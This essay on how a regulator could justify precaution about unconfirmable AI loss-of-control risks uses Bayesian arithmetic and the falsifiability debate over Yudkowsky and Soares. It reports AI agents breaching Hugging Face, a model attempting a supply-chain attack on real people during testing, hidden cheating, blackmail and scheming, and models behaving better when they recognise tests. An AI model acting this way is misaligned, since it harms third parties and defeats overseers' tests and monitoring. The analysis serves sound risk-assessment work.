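# Justifying precaution about AI risks that cannot be confirmed before harm occurs

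## The decision and the terms needed to describe it

Precaution means giving something up now to guard against a harm that nobody has shown will happen. In debates about artificial intelligence, it is hardest to justify for systems that do not exist yet. Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control and cause an irreversible catastrophe, possibly as bad as human extinction. Others find this implausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, attributes the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

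Suppose a developer has the chips, data and money to build a system more capable than any now running, and asks a regulator for permission. Some experts the regulator consults say the system might escape human control. Others say it will lack the ability to do so, or that monitoring would catch the attempt. Nobody can show who is right without building it. The regulator can approve the request, refuse it, or tell the developer to ask again in a year.

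No US agency has quite the power of the imaginary regulator. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review of the most advanced models but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The company therefore decides in practice, and its calculation may differ from a government's. Many of the harms fall on third parties, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a firm that counts only its own losses will estimate a smaller loss from catastrophe. The imaginary regulator counts everyone's losses, which keeps the example simple.

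Permission has to cover building and testing as well as release, because a check on public launch cannot prevent harm that occurs earlier. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents at the time, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced a brief by 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly.

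### Why proof and harm could arrive together

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it more loosely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An episode that engineers end within days could meet the panel's definition, and people could study it afterwards. Bengio and colleagues' definition more or less requires the loss of control to be irreversible. A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it at a cost that those affected could bear, and this irreversibility makes the risk hard to prove.

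According to the Report, control is lost in this sense only when three conditions coincide: the system is capable of undermining control, it has a propensity to use that capability, and its setting gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The usual worry about propensity is misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment can arise unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for collecting a coin that always lay in the same place. The agent learned to go to that place instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

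A decisive test of the experts' warning would have to supply all three conditions at once, and each safer test leaves something out. A weaker model lacks the capability, and a sealed test environment removes the opportunity. A model that recognises the test may behave differently during it, which would hide its propensity. Researchers can remove these defects only by giving the full-strength system access to the real world. If the warning is right, that test would confirm it by causing the catastrophe.

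A year of good behaviour doesn't show that an AI system is safe, because the system may not have encountered the circumstances in which it would behave badly. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the UN panel's Preliminary Report found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

With most technologies, people can learn from failures and correct them. If a crash exposes a flaw in an aircraft, airlines can ground the rest of the fleet. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity because those fields learned to manage danger through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Qinghua Lu, one of its members, adds that such practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. Learning from an incident also requires that people can still change course afterward, and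 in the worst scenarios they could not.

An unconfirmable risk is one whose existence only the harm itself could decisively show. Weaker evidence may appear earlier, and the Hugging Face breach is a candidate. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Nine months later, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. He also chaired the Report, so the two documents are not independent evidence. The panel is cautious about what the breach shows, neither predicting severe loss of control nor treating the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

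### The evidence dilemma

A regulator who would rather wait for better evidence faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

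The Report gives two main reasons for the slowness. The first is scientific. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and pre-release tests are a poor guide to real-world behaviour. The second is that developers know more about their own systems than outsiders do, such as which safety problems came up during development. Outsiders can't easily find out for themselves, since building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month.

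Both sides of the dilemma already have examples. Some rules use the amount of computing power that goes into training a model to decide how much scrutiny it needs. Developers have since found that they can also improve performance by using more computing power while the model works on an answer. A training threshold doesn't count this additional computing power, so the rule can stay in force and miss some of the models it was meant for. On the other side, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. The regulator is being asked to accept the same kind of reasoning on a far larger scale.

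Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their dilemma covers very different risks. Waiting to act on fraud or job losses allows harm, but evidence accumulates in the meantime. Waiting is worse in this respect when a risk is unconfirmable, because conclusive evidence would come only with the harm. The UN panel's Preliminary Report makes a similar point. According to a summary reposted by the research blog beSpacific in *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, governments cannot regulate AI well without scientific evidence, but by the time that evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it.

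*Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, describes analysts who think it misguided to wait for direct evidence of the most extreme risks, because those risks may materialise before a solid body of evidence can form. These analysts often rely on thought experiments and extrapolation instead. Others give more weight to failures in actual deployments, to labour-market data or to the slow pace at which high-stakes institutions adopt AI. The report doesn't side with either group. It suggests asking of any proposal whether the relevant evidence is likely to arrive in time for policymakers to change course, and whether anyone can speed up its collection. Those seem the right questions, though they leave open what to do when the evidence probably won't arrive in time.

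### Terms for weighing evidence and mistakes

If proof is unavailable, the regulator has to work with probabilities. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, someone who starts with a 10% probability that a system is dangerous has odds of 1 to 9. An observation that is three times as probable if the system is dangerous moves those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A ratio of 1 would leave the probability at 10%.

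The Hugging Face breach shows why the ratio can be hard to agree on. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment, when in their view it was a failure of corporate and environmental oversight. If careless security would have led to much the same breach whether or not the models were misaligned, the ratio is close to 1 and the breach should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely misalignment is.

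The two sides are closer than that title suggests. The panel's own default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that form their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The two readings probably diverge over concealment, because weak security explains how agents got out but does less to explain why they would hide their actions. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, describes agents that altered their answers to hide their cheating. Such a detail could carry a higher ratio than a breach alone. But hiding cheating on an assigned task is far from an irreversible escape, so the detail is stronger evidence of misalignment than of catastrophe.

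A decision depends on how much each possible outcome matters as well as how likely it is. The expected value of an option combines the two: it is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, a coin toss that pays 10 on heads and costs 4 on tails has an expected value of 3.

The regulator can make two mistakes about whether a danger exists. A false alarm is taking precautions against a danger that isn't real, and a missed alarm is failing to take precautions against one that is. The risk of acting too early that the Report describes overlaps with false alarms, but it also includes adopting a badly designed rule, which can be useless even when the danger is real.

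### The running example

A small table can summarize the regulator's choice. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured, and are round to keep the arithmetic easy. Building a safe system has a value of 100, building a dangerous one has a value of −1,000, and never building has a value of 0. Delay means doing a year of safety research before deciding whether to build, which lowers the value of a safe system from 100 to 95. If the system is dangerous, the research has a 0.5 probability of revealing this, in which case the developer cancels the project, for a value of 0. The probability that the system is dangerous is *p*.

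| Option | Value if the system is safe | Value if the system is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 | −1,000 | 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* |
| Delay for a year | 95 | −500 on average | 95(1 − *p*) − 500*p* |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −500 is an expected value. Half the time the research exposes the danger and the loss is 0. The other half it finds nothing, the developer goes ahead, and the loss is 1,000. The units are arbitrary, because multiplying every value in the table by the same positive number would leave the options in the same order. People will dispute the relative sizes of the values, though. Anyone who takes extinction seriously will think a loss of only ten times the benefit is far too small.

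The table also relies on four less obvious assumptions: the research never wrongly finds a safe system dangerous; a developer who goes ahead at once gets no warning in time to stop; no rival builds the same system during the year of delay or after a refusal; and every system is either safe or dangerous. Each can be challenged, and some probably favour delay.

The table leaves *p* blank, so the regulator should first find out what anyone could observe before the harm, then settle on a starting probability and how far to trust it. The next step is to estimate the losses from a false alarm and a missed alarm, which determine the break-even probabilities, the values of *p* at which two options are worth the same. The case for delay also depends on that 0.5, so the regulator has to ask whether it would learn anything by waiting a year. If the experts can't agree on *p* even roughly, expected value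 may be the wrong tool, and the regulator needs a decision rule for disputed probabilities, such as one of the precautionary principles. The regulator then has to check that the argument would not justify stopping almost any new technology about which somebody can imagine a disaster. The last step is to choose a measure in proportion to the danger and set the terms for ending it.

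## Find out what could be observed before the harm

Experts warn the regulator that the new system might escape human control. Before anyone estimates how likely that is, the regulator should ask them what they expect to see before it happens. Some of their warnings imply a specific prediction, such as that a kind of misbehaviour should become more common as models improve, while others turn out to fit anything that could happen.

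One way to sort claims about risk is by what could count against them while there is still time to act.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could count against it before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with every observation | A truly advanced AI will turn on humanity, and one that doesn't was never truly advanced | Nothing, however long people wait |
| Testable only by the harm | The first system able to overpower humanity will do so, whatever weaker systems did | Nothing, though building that system would settle it |
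| Making some earlier predictions | Training for results gives models hidden goals, which appear first as concealed cheating and later as loss of control | Concealed cheating that becomes rarer as models improve |
| Testable now at a price | This model can break into a well-defended company network | Repeated failure on a realistic copy of such a network |

A regulator cannot use a claim that is compatible with every observation. Such a claim sounds like a warning about the developer's system, but it does not help the regulator tell whether that system is one of the truly advanced ones. The regulator can ask the claim's author to rewrite it and should otherwise leave it out.

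An unconfirmable risk can still have early signs, because "unconfirmable" means only that no evidence short of the harm would be decisive. If concealed cheating is expected to come before the harm, for example, the regulator can start counting cases now and adjust the probability of harm according to whether they appear.

Realistic tests can be dangerous, so anyone who demands them is asking somebody to take that risk. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the developer Anthropic. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model attempted a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is slipped into software that others rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task.

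To place a claim in the table, the regulator needs a rival claim to compare it with, usually the developer's assurance that the system will stay under control. Each side writes down what it expects to observe by some date, short of the catastrophe. If the lists differ, the warning makes earlier predictions, and the regulator can ask whether anyone could produce an observation now that would distinguish the two claims, and what that would cost. If the lists match, the regulator can ask whether any outcome, including the catastrophe itself, would make either side concede. If none would, the claim belongs with those that are compatible with everything.

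The warning about the developer's system needs to be split into parts before anyone looks for what could be observed. Loss of control requires a system to have the capability, the propensity and the opportunity. An inspection of the developer's security would show a lot about opportunity. Tests on the developer's current best model would show how much of the capability already exists, and the regulator could extrapolate to the next model. Nobody can safely observe the propensity of a system strong enough to take control. Inspectors could therefore check parts of the warning this month, even though it looks untestable as a whole. If they found that the opportunity was missing, the probability of catastrophe would fall whatever the system's propensity.

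A claim that can't be tested before the harm may also become testable later. If researchers learned to read a model's goals directly from its internal workings, they could, with enough effort, test many claims that now seem testable only by letting the harm occur. Regulators should probably treat the label "untestable" as provisional, because it often means only that nobody has thought of a test yet.

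### The gap between before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument that tests on weaker systems can't settle the matter. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and Soares is its president. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) rejects the argument but quotes its central passage at length.

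The argument is roughly that before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist engineers who want to change its goals. After that point, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can run as many tests as they like on weaker systems, but worry that the results won't carry over to stronger ones. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, quotes their view that an AI weak enough to test safely "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. MIRI argued similarly in its 2024 communications strategy that a demonstration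 can't really show the capabilities that worry it most, and that by the time one could, it would be too late. MIRI added that it supports other people's efforts to demonstrate intermediate or precursor capabilities, which suggests that it expects some to exist.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize and report that critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious stake in the question. They reply that there is no sharp line between before and after. Most technologies develop in increments, they argue, and there is a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft, for instance, is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. They say AI systems will enter that middle range too, able to resist control in some circumstances but not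 others, and that people will observe and correct problems there.

They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make their descendants smarter. After many generations the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, yet it would be odd to say that humanity had only one try at making the programme safe, because people would have had a chance to notice trouble in each generation. They also point out that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

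Kraus is less sure than either side but shares part of this objection. Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first ones past the point of no return. They may be thinking of something like the jump from chimpanzee to human intelligence, which came with brains only several times larger. Such a jump is possible but far from certain, and without it, step-by-step safety work could remain useful.

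AI will very likely pass through intermediate stages, but it is harder to say whether those stages will show us how stronger systems will behave, because what a system could gain by misbehaving changes along with its strength. A system that would lose a fight with its developers has a reason to cooperate whether or not it shares their aims, and it no longer has that reason once it would win. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be making this point when they write about enslaved dragons that behave until they are fully grown and then roast their owners, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the analogy because dragons don't exist, but that doesn't answer the point about incentives.

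However, waiting for the right moment is difficult. There will be many systems of middling ability, and each one with bad aims would have to judge its own chances correctly and hold back. Some should misjudge and act too soon. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory does make an earlier prediction, which is that people will see clumsy, premature attempts before any competent one. The closest examples so far are the breach of Hugging Face and the attack during UK AISI's test, though neither was an attempt to take over anything. They do show that mid-range models can misbehave in the open, where people can study them, and to that extent they support Barnett and colleagues.

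### The charge of unfalsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask for a theory supported by evidence from systems people can examine. They call a theory about today's training methods "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems.

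The online supplement to the book offers evidence from existing models. Its six items include blackmail and scheming by Claude Opus 4, and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what one would expect if training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is distinctly human behaviour, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better. They disagree about which theory makes the behaviour more likely, but this is perhaps the wrong comparison for a regulator, who wants to know whether the system is dangerous. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues calls the alien part a red herring, since a human who became superintelligent would probably have selfish preferences and would also be a serious risk.

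Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the friendliness of today's chatbots. Developers trained these models until they said friendly things, so the models would say them whatever their underlying goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could argue this way about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but a plot is implausible without specific evidence for it.

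Most people would eat the cookies, even though being offered them is no evidence that the coworker is innocent. Suppose a poisoner would certainly bring cookies that day, while an innocent colleague does so one day in fifty. The likelihood ratio is then 50 in favour of poison. If one colleague in 100 million is a poisoner, the probability of poison after the cookies arrive is still only about one in 2 million. So the eater relies on the prior, which comes from long experience of colleagues. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people. The parallel works if the prior for a dangerous AI is also tiny, which is the point in dispute.

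Barnett had made a similar complaint in 2024, in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied there that people misuse the idea of falsifiability, which he sees as a relation between two theories. On this view, calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, in which case the rival is unfalsifiable too. He thinks a critic who says "this is unfalsifiable, therefore it's false" should say instead that the rival seemed more plausible to begin with and that no evidence is coming to change that.

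The regulator needs to scrutinize the developer's assurance as closely as the experts' warning, because both are forecasts about a system nobody has built. The developer is predicting that a system stronger than any now running will stay under control. If the warning and the assurance imply the same observations until that system exists, no observation made before then can favor one over the other.

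One answer to Kokotajlo is that the relation isn't fully symmetric. If one person claims that a certain dam will one day burst and another claims that it never will, a burst tomorrow would refute the second claim, but even a century without one wouldn't strictly refute the first. Only the reassuring claim is falsifiable in the ordinary sense. An open-ended prophecy that AI will some day destroy humanity is unfalsifiable in the same way as the claim that the dam will burst.

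This seems right as a matter of definition, but I doubt it helps the developer much.

Only the catastrophe would refute the assurance, and by then nobody could use the result. The asymmetry also shrinks once both sides commit to a date. "This system will escape within a year of its completion" is as easy to refute as its denial. Even without a date, each year without a burst is slight evidence against the claim that the dam will burst, as long as whoever made the claim gave some probability to a burst that year.

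Barnett doesn't apply the label to everyone who is worried. In that discussion, he told Kokotajlo that he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo answered that his views are like MIRI's, only less extreme. So two people can hold much the same fear even if only one of them states it in a way that earlier evidence can test.

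Barnett's 2024 comment under MIRI's strategy post also argues that anyone whose model of the world supports sweeping claims with high confidence should be able to derive new predictions about the years before the disaster. Barnett says Yudkowsky's response is that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points, and calls this a cop-out. Other commenters defended the response, arguing that scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now, and that people saw birds fly and guessed, centuries before the first aeroplane, that humans could too.

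The examples support less than they seem to. As another commenter pointed out, a forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say beforehand where it will appear in the sky. The example of flight is better, since birds showed that flight was possible without showing how people could achieve it. An argument that shows only that something is possible can justify taking a danger seriously, but it can't by itself justify near-certainty.

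Some readers think the demand for evidence is misplaced altogether. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argues that many dangerous behaviours won't appear until systems are very capable, so the case for expecting them has to rest on logic. The commenter adds that when researchers demonstrate such behaviour early, people dismiss the result as artificial.

Theory can establish a harm that nobody has yet seen. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose enormous damage people could reliably predict without first watching one explode. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested that design at full scale. But physicists had by then measured fission in the laboratory and run chain reactions in reactors, so their theory had passed many smaller tests. Nobody has a theory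 of AI motivation with a record like that. The comparison is therefore a good reply to the claim that only an observed disaster can justify action, but it doesn't answer Barnett and colleagues, who are asking for the smaller tests.

### What missing evidence does to a probability

Suppose the regulator starts from a 3% probability that the system is dangerous, a placeholder for whatever the available forecasts and arguments support. If the experts and the developer expect the same observations over the next year, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 3% whatever the regulator observes.

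People mistakenly treat an untestable danger as if its probability were zero, or assume it is about as likely as not because nobody can rule it out. The arithmetic supports neither assumption, because it depends entirely on the 3% estimate.

Finding no evidence of danger should lower the estimated risk only to the extent that evidence would be expected if the danger were real. In the running example, a year of research would expose half of all dangerous systems and never mistake a safe one for dangerous. If that research found nothing, the estimate would fall from 3% to about 1.5%. If the research had no chance of finding anything, the estimate would stay at 3%, even though the final report might read exactly the same.

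By the same reasoning, if a clean result would lower the probability of danger, a bad result must raise it, and the two changes must balance once each is weighted by how likely that result is. So an expert can't say that misbehaviour would confirm the danger while good behaviour would only show how well the system hides it. A particular system may be hiding the danger, but then the expert should have expected good behaviour and been surprised by bad behaviour. A developer likewise can't count every passed test as reassurance and explain away every failure as a fault in the test.

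### When untestability does count against a claim

Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is untestable. They also say that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. These complaints look inconsistent, because if the theory predicts that, it is testable and its prediction has fared badly. Both complaints can hold only if the theory has changed. Barnett and colleagues think something like this happened when language models proved easy to make friendly, and Yudkowsky and Soares said their views had always been compatible with such models. The essay leaves open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted old claims or had made claims too vague to be disproved.

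Revising a claim in this way should lower its probability, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the 3% is split between two versions of the warning. The first, at 2%, holds that weaker models will give unmistakable signs of hostility by a certain date. The second, at 1%, holds that there will be no signs. If the date passes without any signs, the first version is ruled out and the second has 1 part in the remaining 98, or about 1%. Someone who retreats to the second version and still gives it 3% has moved probability to it after seeing the result, without acknowledging the change.

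Experts can have good reason to revise a warning, as scientists do when they amend theories, and a revised warning can regain credibility by making new predictions. The regulator needs a dated record of what the experts expected before the last generation of models came out, so that anyone can check whether the warning has changed since.

The other bad sign is high confidence without evidence to support it. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Getting from 3% to 99.5% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of more than 6,000. Even starting from 50%, it takes a ratio of 199. If a theory predicts nothing observable before the end, no observation can have supplied that evidence, so the confidence has to come from argument alone. But a valid argument justifies confidence in its conclusion only if there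 is reason to be confident in its premises, and premises about how trained systems behave are empirical.

The rule applies equally to reassurance. A developer who starts at 3% and puts the danger at one in a million needs a ratio of about 31,000 in the other direction. Kraus thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory, which seems fair. An expert who says "perhaps 3%, and I can't test it" claims much less than either of them, so untestability is hardly an objection.

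### Why survival so far is weak evidence

The most natural argument for the developer is that nothing terrible has happened yet. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, often with new tools and powers. They argue that if these systems were secretly hostile, someone should have noticed.

How much the absence of a disaster so far should lower the probability depends on how much of the danger should have been visible in weaker systems. Suppose that, if the warning is true, there was a 10% chance that existing models would already have caused an unmistakable loss of control. The absence of such an event then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and the 3% falls only to 2.7%. If the chance was 70%, the ratio is 0.3 and the probability falls to 0.9%. Yudkowsky and Soares would pick a chance near 10%, because they think today's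 models couldn't succeed and that training selects for friendly talk. Barnett and colleagues would pick a higher one. Counting more quiet days with the same models doesn't resolve this, because those days provide little evidence about more capable models.

Good behaviour is still better evidence than bare survival, because it bears on a model's propensities and there is some reason to expect a successor built by similar methods to resemble that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites experience with the company's earlier models as one argument that its models have no severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. The report also lists limitations. One is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which is the before-and-after argument again. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

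### What a passed test is worth

Testing works better than waiting because researchers can design tests on which safe and dangerous systems should behave differently. Suppose safe systems pass the regulator's test 99% of the time and dangerous ones pass only 20% of the time. If 3% of 10,000 systems are dangerous, about 9,603 of the 9,700 safe systems pass, and so do 60 of the 300 dangerous ones. The probability that a system that passes is dangerous is therefore 60 in 9,663, or about 0.6%.

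Now suppose the dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well during it, so that 90% of them pass. The passes then include 270 dangerous systems instead of 60, and the probability that a system that passes is dangerous is 270 in 9,873, or 2.7%. The test looks the same from outside, and nearly every system still passes it, but passing now provides almost no reassurance.

| | Dangerous systems pass 20% of the time | Dangerous systems pass 90% of the time |
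|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger before the test | 3% | 3% |
| After a pass | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| After a failure | 71% | 24% |

In the bottom row, most dangerous systems recognise the test and pass it, but a failure still raises the probability eightfold because safe systems so rarely fail. A regulator that suspects models recognise its tests should discount passes heavily but still take failures seriously.

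Repeating the test probably helps little, because a system that recognises one test will tend to recognise the next nine. Ten independent passes would lower the 3% to about 1.2%, even with the 90% pass rate, but if the system recognises all ten tests, ten passes are worth little more than one.

Some AI models already show evaluation awareness, the recognition that they are probably being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the figures Anthropic published for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural audits. They found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%.

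Those percentages are not pass rates, because a model that notices a test might behave the same as it otherwise would, or better, or worse. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. The regulator needs that estimate to determine which column of the table is correct.

A small experiment from the same month gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added at the start stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task whose flaws were accidental. The work took a couple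 of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model working it out. Still, anyone who had seen only the 7% result would have judged the model much too favourably.

A harmless system might conceivably fail a test because it thinks the test is simulated and nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues reran UK AISI's July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on grounds that didn't hold up, that its targets were simulated. If one safe system in ten failed for this reason, a failure on the regulator's original test would raise the probability of danger to 20% instead of 71%. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when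 a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and the arithmetic supports this, since 20% is still far above 3%.

Newer models did better in that scenario, but it is unclear whether they would also do better in real use. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why its successors behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of the test. An improvement due to training should carry over to real use, but one due to test awareness may not. Other sources of evidence may also be getting weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

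The regulator could ask the developer to measure the missing pass rate. Engineers would train some models to have a hidden defect, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many of the defective models pass the test. If seven in ten passed, a pass would lower the 3% only to 2.1%. The true risk may be higher, because a planted defect is probably easier to find than an unintended one.

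## Set a starting probability and say how far it can be trusted

The 3% in these calculations has been a placeholder. Since weak tests barely change it, the regulator needs some reason to start there instead of at 0.1% or 30%. It could count similar events in the past, break the danger into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask people who study AI or have a record of good forecasts.

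### Counting similar events

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. The insurer assumes that whatever caused their accidents will keep causing them at about the same rate. No choice of class is uniquely correct, but this hardly matters for car insurance. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates from different classes might differ by 20% or so, which is good enough for an insurer.

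They think nothing is comparable to human extinction caused by AI. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but nobody can work out from these how likely humans are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

The starting probability depends heavily on which earlier technologies the developer's system is compared to. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of disaster on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without one. Someone who thinks the system resembles 31 earlier technologies that people feared, none of which ended in catastrophe, gets 1 in 33, or 3%, while someone who counts 261 such technologies gets 0.38%. History doesn't settle which list is right. The formula also assumes a prior in which every underlying rate of disaster is equally likely before any trials.

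Extinctions are also hard to count because nobody survives them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this affected the safety case for a particle collider. Physicists had argued that similar collisions happen constantly in nature and have not destroyed the Earth. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone alive to make this argument would be on a surviving planet, even in a universe where most planets are destroyed.

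Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids better, although nobody has recorded an impact that caused a global catastrophe. They have data on thousands of small impacts and a physical model that relates an asteroid's size to how often asteroids that large hit Earth. Nobody has a similar way to relate small AI failures to large ones. Incidents like the Hugging Face breach might eventually provide one, but there have been few so far, and nobody knows how to extrapolate from them to a permanent loss of control.

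### Multiplying premises

Without a good reference class, the regulator can ask what would have to be true for the catastrophe to happen. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems outside human control will cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

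| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it so that it won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
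| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith finds the third premise especially hard to judge. Today's training methods select for behaviour that developers can measure, and developers neither directly control nor understand the objectives that result. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless the system is actively deceptive. Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of humans losing control.

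The regulator should adjust the 5% to fit this case. The developer can build the new system and wants to, so if the system would have the abilities in the first premise, the first two premises are already settled. The probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10%. But that figure covers every such system deployed by 2070, and this developer is asking to build only one.

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can give a result that is too high or too low. It can be too low because few people like to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. Someone who never goes above 90% gets at most 53% from six premises and 28% from twelve. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise, for example, the world has already failed to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster, which should make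 a person more pessimistic about its chances of stopping a larger one. Catastrophe could also happen without every premise being true, so Carlsmith treats 5% as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe and would add perhaps a percentage point or two.

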